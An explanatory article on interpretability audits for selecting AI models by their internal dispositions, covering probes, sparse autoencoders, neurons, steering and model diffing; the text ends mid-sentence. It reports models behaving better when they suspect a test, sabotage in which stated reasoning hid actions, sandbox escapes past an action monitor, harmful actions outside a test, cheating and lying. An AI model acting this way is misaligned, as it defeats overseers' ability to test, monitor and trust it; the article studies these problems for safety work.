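# Interpretability audits as a way to select AI systems by their internal dispositions

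## Why would a developer want to select on what is inside a model?

In an interpretability audit, researchers examine an AI model's inner workings, usually alongside ordinary tests, to find out what the model tends to do. Some AI companies already audit models this way before release. Some researchers propose also using the findings to decide which models a company keeps training, discards or deploys.

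These audits mostly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A large language model consists of billions of numbers called *weights*, which training sets and which normally stay fixed while people use the model. As the model processes a text, each layer uses the weights to compute a new set of numbers called *activations*, which are specific to that computation. The model computes its next word from the last layer's activations. Developers design the training procedure but don't write the weights by hand, so they have to find out afterward what sort of model the training produced.

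### Where developers already choose

Developers select at several points. The finest-grained is the weight update. During training, the model produces an output, a scoring rule grades it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the grade. Over many repetitions, this favours whatever internal machinery led to good grades. Developers also choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, because the last copy is not always the best. Finally, they run parts of the training procedure several times, with different data, scoring rules or random starting values, and carry one result forward.

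The fourth point is release, which is rarely a yes-or-no decision. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, offers one underlying model as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply for access. Deployment inside the company is a separate step, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review that comes before it.

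A *gate* is a point at which a developer decides, based on some finding, whether to train a model further, discard it, delay it or release it. Choosing a checkpoint, choosing a training run and releasing a model can all serve as gates, because a person can stop and inspect the model first. A weight update is different because the grade directly changes the model.

The findings developers use in these decisions are mostly records of what a model did when given a task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report that accompanies the release, lists tests of how the model handles harmful requests, whether it helps with malicious coding or influence campaigns, and how well it resists instructions hidden in the material it reads. No formula turns such results into a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the latest card, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's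 risk assessments this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

### Disposition and behaviour

A *disposition* is a model's tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not any test brings it out. Behaviour is what the model was recorded doing.

Suppose a company is choosing between two models to process invoices. Model A flags every duplicate invoice. Model B flags duplicates when the prompt suggests that a person will check the work, and otherwise pays them, which takes fewer steps. The company tests both models on 500 duplicates, but every test prompt happens to mention a reviewer, so both models flag all 500. The company might well choose B because it is slightly cheaper to run. Some months later, B processes a night batch that no one will review and pays the duplicate invoices in it.

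This can happen without B plotting anything. B only needs a tendency that depends on a condition the tests miss. Both kinds of model pass equally often, so if a fifth of the candidates were like B before testing, a fifth of the models that pass are too. A scoring rule based only on flagged duplicates also gives both models full marks, so the weight updates don't push a B to become an A, though training on other tasks may move it closer to A or further away. Anthropic's risk report similarly distinguishes pervasive misalignment, in which a model works against its developers' intentions in all contexts, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some circumstances. The report lists as a limitation that context-dependent forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

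Developers can select only on traits they can observe, or on something observable that goes along with them. This limits the common reassurance that people control which traits spread among AI systems because they decide what to train, copy and deploy, much as breeders control the traits of cattle. An unobserved trait can become common or rare by accident, or because it is attached to something the developer did want. In the invoice case, B's bad disposition has an advantage because B is cheaper. Cattle breeders face a similar problem with bulls, which give no milk, so they judge a bull by his daughters' yield and, more recently, by markers in his DNA. Selecting on a model's internals would be a similar step, and its value would depend on how strongly the internal marker is linked to the trait.

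None of this would matter much if tests resembled real use closely enough to trigger every worrying disposition. For a while, a developer could hope this was at least roughly true.

### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The recognition may appear in the model's writing or only in its activations. It is harder for testers to deal with than other gaps in a test. They can discover by chance that B's condition is a mention of a reviewer if they vary their prompts, but when the condition is that the prompt looks like a test, every prompt they write is liable to satisfy it.

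The problem was clear by the autumn of 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers examined the activations of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, during behavioural tests. According to the results accompanying Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the activations in about 29% of transcripts indicated that the model suspected a test but did not say so. In its June summary of the tests on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called rates of evaluation awareness significant and "not always verbalized".

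The newest figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. AISI published its results on December 2, 2026 and summarised them in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

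Anthropic has made a similar admission about Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the company's statement that the model voices suspicion of tests more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The system card also scores how far the model inwardly treated each situation as a test, a measure analyzed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test transcript, and a judge then assigns a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

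The 29%, 43% and 96% figures come from different tests and count different things, so they do not show a trend. A model that considers whether it is being tested may also conclude that it is not, or carry on exactly as before. Anthropic's stated aim is a model that behaves consistently whatever it believes about its situation, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. cheema complains that the card gives almost no estimate of how far Mythos 5.2 falls short of this, or in which direction. There is some evidence for earlier models. When Anthropic's researchers reduced the internal activity in Mythos Preview that represented being in a test, its conduct became slightly worse. The same intervention on Opus 4.7 raised deception by more than it had in previous models.

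A small experiment on Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, suggests what a large effect would look like. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut built in, and added one sentence to the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The same change made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next best, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed grading, and peralice came to think that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took a couple of days, and the drop from 34% to 7% rests on a single environment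 and a single added sentence, chosen because it was the most telling prompt change in an earlier post, so the result is only a lead. If it holds up, though, a developer choosing by the honeypot scores would have put Fable 5.2 far ahead on honesty because it behaves better when it recognises a test.

Anthropic and AISI, two well-equipped institutions, have already run into this difficulty after a real incident. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better when the investigators tested them, but Anthropic and AISI could not agree why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).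 The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have been better at recognising tests. As with models A and B, the two explanations predict the same good behaviour in the test and different behaviour elsewhere.

Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even when the model thinks the test isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's part of that inquiry, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the scene is a simulation. A failure therefore still counts heavily against a model, but a pass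 is weaker evidence the better the model is at spotting tests. This is a problem for release decisions based on tests, which depend mainly on how much a pass is worth.

### Other remedies, and the case for looking inside

Evaluators can try to make tests indistinguishable from real work. They had some success in late 2025, when four leading models were asked to tell realistic test sessions from genuine coding sessions and did little better than chance. Given the figures above, it is doubtful that this would hold for the models of December 2026. In any case, evaluators have to make their tests realistic enough again for each new model.

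They have also found it useful to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. When AISI tested Mythos Preview for sabotage, evaluators compared the model's written reasoning with the work it presented. In the runs where the model continued a sabotage that earlier reasoning had discussed, AISI found that the model's reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of cases, against 5–8% for two older models. The final output alone would have looked benign. But written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide too. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the December results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning on request, although they struggle to keep this up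 over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know a monitor is present.

A developer also cannot count on catching after release what it missed before. AISI had Mythos 5.2 try to break out of simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) while a monitor checked only its actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI ran the tests with safeguards switched off. In the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

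All of these methods are *black-box*: they use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. *White-box* methods use the weights or the activations. Researchers can, for instance, train a small classifier called a probe to detect one property from the activations, or use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into more recognisable parts. White-box methods appeal to a developer choosing between models A and B because two models that give the same 500 answers may still compute them differently. Something inside B has to track whether a reviewer is present, and it might be detectable even in a test where B behaves well. Anthropic's 43% is already a measurement of this sort, though so far it is used to judge how far to trust the behavioural tests.

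Selecting models on such measurements would require two things. Developers would need to be able to read a model's internals well enough to tell an A from a B without knowing B's condition beforehand. The measurements would also have to stay accurate once developers act on them, because selecting on a measurement favours any model that produces the desired result, whether or not it has the disposition the measurement is meant to detect.

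## What can probes and sparse autoencoders read from a model?

Each activation is a list of several thousand numbers, with one list per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). No one can tell by looking at such a list whether it encodes the information that a reviewer will check the model's work. Researchers have several tools that turn activations into something a person can use. These tools can find different things, largely because some require the auditor to know more before starting than others do.

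### Linear probes

A linear probe needs the most advance knowledge. Suppose an auditor suspects that the invoice models, A and B, treat a prompt differently when it mentions a reviewer. The auditor writes 1,000 prompts, half of which mention one, and labels each prompt 1 or 0. Next, the auditor runs the prompts through a model and saves one activation from each run, for instance the one at a middle layer on the last token. Call this activation h. A standard statistical procedure, logistic regression, then looks for a list of coefficients w, as long as h, and a single number b, such that

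score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for prompts with a reviewer and near 0 for the others. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching coefficient and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and training gave w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. A new prompt with h = (2, −1) has a total of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. A prompt with h = (0.4, 1) has a total of 0.1 and a score of 0.52. The auditor must then choose a threshold. At 0.5 the probe flags both prompts, and at 0.8 it flags only the first. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. To compare probes without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 50%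 for random guessing.

Safety researchers would most like to probe for deception, which is hard to label. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) narrowed the target to statements that a model makes but believes to be false. They assembled 163,016 transcripts and labelled most of them using evidence in the conversation itself, such as a tool returning one result and the assistant reporting another. They trained probes on these transcripts and tested them on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a side task alongside the user's work. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, filled in the answer as "Yes" and then as "No", and compared the probe's two scores. The best probe reached 98.7% AUROC on one set of tasks. The best language model that monitored only the agent's actions reached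 97.7% and cost far more to run.

Another of their experiments resembles the problem of models A and B. It used *planted-behaviour models* (usually called "model organisms"), which researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour to test auditing methods. Two such models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. Without the written reasoning, the two models' transcripts had the same structure, yet the best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on data similar to the probe's training data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

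Two models can therefore give the same answer but differ internally in a way that a classifier can detect. This is encouraging for selecting on internals, though the experiment was easier for the probe than a real audit would be. The probe was a small nonlinear network that read six layers and many tokens together. The researchers also knew which goal to ask about. Model B asserts nothing false when it pays a duplicate invoice, so a falsehood detector could help only if someone asked B how it treats unreviewed batches. Even then, B may not represent its own habit accurately enough for its answer to count as a lie.

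A probe can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. If the prompts that mention a reviewer happen to be longer, the probe may learn to detect length. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), researchers trained deception probes for a small open model on role-play scenarios and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. A search that used labels from the new scenarios found 8 to 15 directions in the activations on which the role-play probe did nearly as well as a probe trained on the new scenarios. When the researchers ranked directions by the role-play probe's own coefficients instead, the result transferred no better than a probe on the whole activation, so the coefficients did not show where the useful signal was.

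Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that a general deception probe is worth pursuing. In their tests, an all-purpose probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. The choice of instructions used to set up the training examples explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. They advise organisations to decide which threat concerns them and build a probe for it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results suggest that more varied data and larger probes can make a detector more general, at least for outright falsehoods. Both approaches require someone to name the property and supply examples of it before a probe can detect it.

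### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that needs no labels. It relies on the guess that models store information by making each activation roughly a sum of a few directions in activation space, drawn from a very large set. The SAE tries to recover that set.

Its encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength f for every item in a dictionary, which may hold a million of them:

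f = ReLU(W·h + c)

Here W and c are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero, so that most items drop out. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant a:

ĥ = a + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts both parts, over a great many activations, to make the following quantity small:

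loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared distance measures how badly the SAE has rebuilt the activation, and the other term adds a penalty for every item it uses. If λ were zero, the SAE could copy the activation by using thousands of items at once, and the auditor would learn nothing from the result. A very high λ would make it use almost no items and lose most of the information. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways, but they still trade accuracy against the number of items used.

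Researchers call the items *features*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the loss doesn't reward a feature for meaning something to a person. Features therefore have to be interpreted after training. A person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a label for what they have in common. Researchers then test how well the label predicts where the feature fires in other text. This test can't distinguish a label that captures what the feature does from one that captures something correlated with it. For example, a feature labelled "supervisor" might respond to formal office prose, and the label would predict well until researchers tested it on text by a supervisor who writes in slang.

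Unlike a probe, the dictionary can reveal a feature the auditor hadn't thought to look for, such as one about reviewers. If the auditor runs model B on some invoices and lists the active features, one might seem to mean "someone will check this". But it would be one of perhaps a hundred features listed for each token, alongside those for currencies, dates and polite requests, and model A's list might well contain it too. The auditor would still have to notice the feature and see why it matters.

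A sparse autoencoder feature can also fail to fire on text that expresses its concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested how often this happens, using a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 passages that activated it, had a language model write 10 new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of the new ones activated the feature. Most features fired reliably. But among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Badly written passages don't explain these failures. People compared passages that had failed to activate a feature with its real examples, without knowing which kind they were looking at, and rated 79% of them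 indistinguishable, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

About 6% of clearly interpretable features fail to fire on at least half of the text their labels describe. An auditor who relied on one of the 23 worst would miss the concept at least four times in five, even though its label looked sound. One known cause is that a specific feature can displace a general one, so that a "math" feature doesn't fire when an "algebra" feature does. Larger dictionaries did worse on average, although using a larger dictionary is the obvious way to capture more concepts. The 6% is probably an underestimate, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out features too rare to supply 15 examples and features that didn't fire reliably on short excerpts. These exclusions removed 79% of the sample from the million-feature dictionary. A disposition that appears once in many thousands of conversations may well depend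 on a rare feature.

### Single neurons

An SAE only approximates the model, so an auditor who reads only its features misses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers could read the model's own neurons instead of using an SAE. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the activation passed onward.

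Much of the field had given up on neurons by 2023, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. An OpenAI project that year could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure, according to an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who had started the project. The essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates much higher figures for Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. It counts each neuron's positive and negative firing separately, and estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how closely weak firings are examined and what counts as a single job.

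The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes the claim easier for others to check. AI agents experimented on the neurons of another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, and distinguishing a passage about invoices from random text is much easier than distinguishing an invoice that someone will review from one that no one will.

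Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron promotes the name "John" for both the Gospel author and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its effect on the output is simple. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

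The main objection so far is that an auditor would have too many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is compatible with the claim that each neuron is readable, but an auditor of a frontier model would have an enormous number to read for every word and would need some way of choosing where to look.

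Choosing which neurons to use is manageable when an auditor knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That is a reasonable tradeoff for an auditor who has a suspicion but no labelled data.

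### Turning a feature up or down

Probe scores, feature labels and neuron descriptions show which activations occur with which texts. To test whether an internal state affects the output, researchers change the state and observe what the model produces, a method called *steering*. While the model is running, they replace an activation h with h + αd, where d is a feature's direction. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. They can also replace one feature with another.

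In the standard example, which Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the Texas feature contributed to the original answer, because replacing a feature that merely accompanied the word "Dallas" should not have produced California's capital.

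Steering needs controls, because a large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model. Researchers compare the effect with that of a random direction and check that the output still makes sense. With these controls, steering is the clearest way to tell the invoice models apart. An auditor could weaken the reviewer feature while each model processes a duplicate invoice, using the same prompt as in the test that both models passed. The auditor would expect A to keep flagging the invoice and B to start paying it. But the auditor would first have to find the feature, and the dictionary might not contain it.

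### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose whole models into parts and explain how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted to work that can be used sooner in safety, partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a tool that suits this purpose because its readings are in English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

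They make two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation where a word would normally enter and writes a few short snippets about it. The other, the reconstructor, has to produce the original activation from those snippets alone. Training minimizes the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets. The finished systems score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means exact recovery.

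This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalised it for drifting from that starting point. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

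The method helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of that model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The explanations repeatedly mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched to it, as if the model had taken the user for, say, a Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left untranslated. A probe probably would not have helped, because no one had thought to check whether the model was guessing users' native languages.

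The explanations also showed signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these signs appeared 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding, on 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them showed a sign, so these rates don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, this procedure found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the sample missed the part of a long response where the model expressed it.

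Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an AI agent that was auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of planted odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. All of the habits served a hidden motive of exploiting known errors in the system that graded the model's answers. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it. Auditors using SAE features found individual habits like the chocolate but not the motive. The result depended on which layer the tool read. Its explanations mentioned the grading errors when it read a layer just before the middle of the model, but not when it read one two-thirds of the way through. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work on the same kind of model had located the relevant feature there, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar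 model would not have such work to rely on.

The natural language autoencoder requires less advance knowledge of what to look for than the other instruments do. But it takes a lot of compute, generating about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so auditors can't run it over all of a long transcript. Its explanations also contain false details about the text at a substantial rate, which training did not reduce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and to check them by another method.

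Šekrst and Geld argue that there is a more basic problem than invented details, which is that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that the state is active on apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case the second could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. The original researchers did find that deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they tested only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

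The same doubt applies to the findings on test awareness. To check them, the researchers made test prompts more realistic and steered the model towards and away from the idea of being tested, and the readings changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that encoded only how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way. They add that the advice to verify by other means is hardest to follow where it matters most, because when a model is suspected of a hidden goal, there is no record of its true goals to check against.

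Šekrst and Geld are right about the reconstruction score, but that doesn't make the readings useless. The language-switching explanations helped researchers find faulty data, which anyone could inspect without relying on the score. Šekrst and Geld also suggest a test based on one of the original experiments. A researcher edits the doubtful claim, converts both versions of the text back into activations, steers the model with the difference, and checks whether its behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. An auditor should treat a reading as a lead until it has passed a test like this.

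### Represented, used, disposed

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, SAEs and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. This happens partly because even a random network passes on information about its input, which a probe can pick up. The title refers to a similar false result from 2009, when neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that appeared to respond, because no one had corrected for the number of regions tested.

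Finding that a model represents a concept is weak evidence about its dispositions. Models A and B both read the sentence about the reviewer, so a probe for it might score 99% on each. A model also has to represent deception to follow a detective story or refuse to help with a fraud. In a real case, investigators gave Opus 4.6 a calculation and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Explanations from the natural language autoencoder referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. A separate causal analysis supported the explanation that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied more on that than on the tool.

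A model *uses* a concept if changing its representation of that concept changes what the model does. The Texas experiment shows use in this sense, and weakening the reviewer feature would show whether Model B uses it to decide about duplicates. Model A might use the same feature innocently, to address its report to the right person, so an auditor also has to find out which behaviour depends on the feature.

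If we say B is *disposed* to pay unreviewed duplicates, we are claiming that it will do so across a range of ordinary conditions, and steering only partly supports such a claim. Steering puts the model into a state that real prompts may never produce, often at a strength the researcher picked because it had an effect. Anthropic's researchers steered Mythos Preview and learned that its representation of being in a test affected its behavior in those tests. To learn how it behaves when it is working in a company and nothing suggests a test, they would also need evidence from such situations.

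A model can also have a disposition that leaves no sign in the activations an auditor collects. B's habit is stored in its weights, but activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. When a prompt mentions a reviewer, the computation that leads B to pay a duplicate may not run, and then no probe, dictionary or verbalizer can read it. An auditor who never tries an unreviewed batch could therefore read every activation correctly and still find nothing that distinguishes B from A.

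## What can a comparison with an earlier model reveal?

An auditor who reads model B from scratch has too many features or neurons to choose from. The auditor has less to read if the company also has an earlier invoice model that it has used for a year without trouble. Much of what B computes about currencies, dates and polite requests will match the earlier model, so the auditor can read only what changed. Researchers call this *model diffing*, after the "diff" programs that show which lines of a file differ from the previous version. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to reviewing software, where no programmer would audit a million lines of code to approve an update that changed only 50.

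Unlike a probe, a comparison doesn't require the auditor to name a property in advance. But it helps only if the important changes stand out from the others and the company has good reason to trust the earlier model.

### Features that rise after training

*Fine-tuning* is a further, usually short round of training on a narrower dataset. When that dataset consists of bad answers in one field, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, a model sometimes starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause by comparing GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

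They applied a single sparse autoencoder, with 2.1 million features, to both versions of the model. Both versions processed the same 44 prompts, which tend to bring out the malicious answers, and the researchers computed for each feature i

Δᵢ = average strength of i after fine-tuning − average strength of i before

The researchers ranked the features by Δᵢ and kept the top 1,000. A feature's activation can rise without affecting the model's behavior, so they then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 and had a language model grade the answers. They found ten features that made the original model malicious when strengthened and made the fine-tuned models behave better when weakened. The one with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in the text used to interpret the SAE's features, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

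Among the models the researchers examined, the rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. It also gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good training data, the feature rose substantially once 5% of the examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment on the test. Malicious answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which also scored 0% on the test. A developer choosing between candidates would want this kind of measurement because it can distinguish models that behave equally well when tested.

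However, the researchers had found the feature by studying models that misbehaved openly. They also tried ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona and three features for sarcasm still ranked in the top 100. An auditor could plausibly have spotted them by reading 100 labels. The steering step is harder to do blind, because the grader has to know what bad behaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward because the fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour was already known and easy to grade.

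The ranking also depends on which model serves as the reference. Suppose that fine-tuning on wrong medical advice raises a feature for medical vocabulary from 1.0 to 2.5 and the toxic persona feature from 0.2 to 1.4. Medical vocabulary is harmless, but it ranks higher because it rises by 1.5 and the persona by only 1.2. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore uses a model fine-tuned on good answers in the same field as the reference, instead of the original model. If medical vocabulary is at 2.4 in that model and the persona is still at 0.2, the differences become 0.1 and 1.2, and the persona ranks higher. A company could do this whenever it can train a version of the suspect model on clean data, but that requires knowing which part of the training data is suspect.

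### From differences to causes

A feature that changes only slightly may still have a large effect on behaviour, and a ranking by Δᵢ would discard it before the steering test. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) replaces the ranking with an estimate of each feature's causal role. The method needs only one model. It samples the model repeatedly on the same prompt until it has a bad answer and an acceptable one, then estimates how much each feature contributed to each.

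Doing this exactly would mean resetting two million features one at a time and rerunning the model each time. Attribution approximates all of these results from the slope of the loss:

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation on a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many other prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The second factor therefore measures how far the feature is above its usual level. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer, and g is the gradient of the loss, so g·d measures how quickly the loss rises as the feature gets stronger.

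Suppose a feature is 2 units above its usual level and g·d is −0.4 for the bad answer. Then δ is 0.8, so returning the feature to its usual level would make the bad answer about 2.2 times less likely, if the slope stays roughly constant. If g·d is 0.1 for the acceptable answer, δ is −0.2. The feature's score is the difference between the two δ values, 1.0, which the researchers average over tokens and over many pairs of answers.

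They tried this on a model with emergent misalignment, using 35 pairs of answers, and on one that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation. The same feature, which responds to provocative political writing, came first for both models. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

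Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the advantage to grow after broader training, which changes many features unrelated to the fault. But attribution starts from examples of the bad answer, and an auditor would have none for Model B, which flagged all 500 duplicates in its test. The method is better suited to explaining a known fault than to finding a hidden one.

### One dictionary for two models

OpenAI could use a single SAE for both versions because a short fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal code intact. A company's next model may instead have a new architecture, with a different number of layers and activations of a different length. For such cases an auditor can use a *crosscoder*, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in a 2024 note in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a single strength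 f, computed from both models' activations on the same text, but it has two directions, one for each model:

ĥ(old) = f₁d₁(old) + f₂d₂(old) + …

ĥ(new) = f₁d₁(new) + f₂d₂(new) + …

To find out whose feature it is, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

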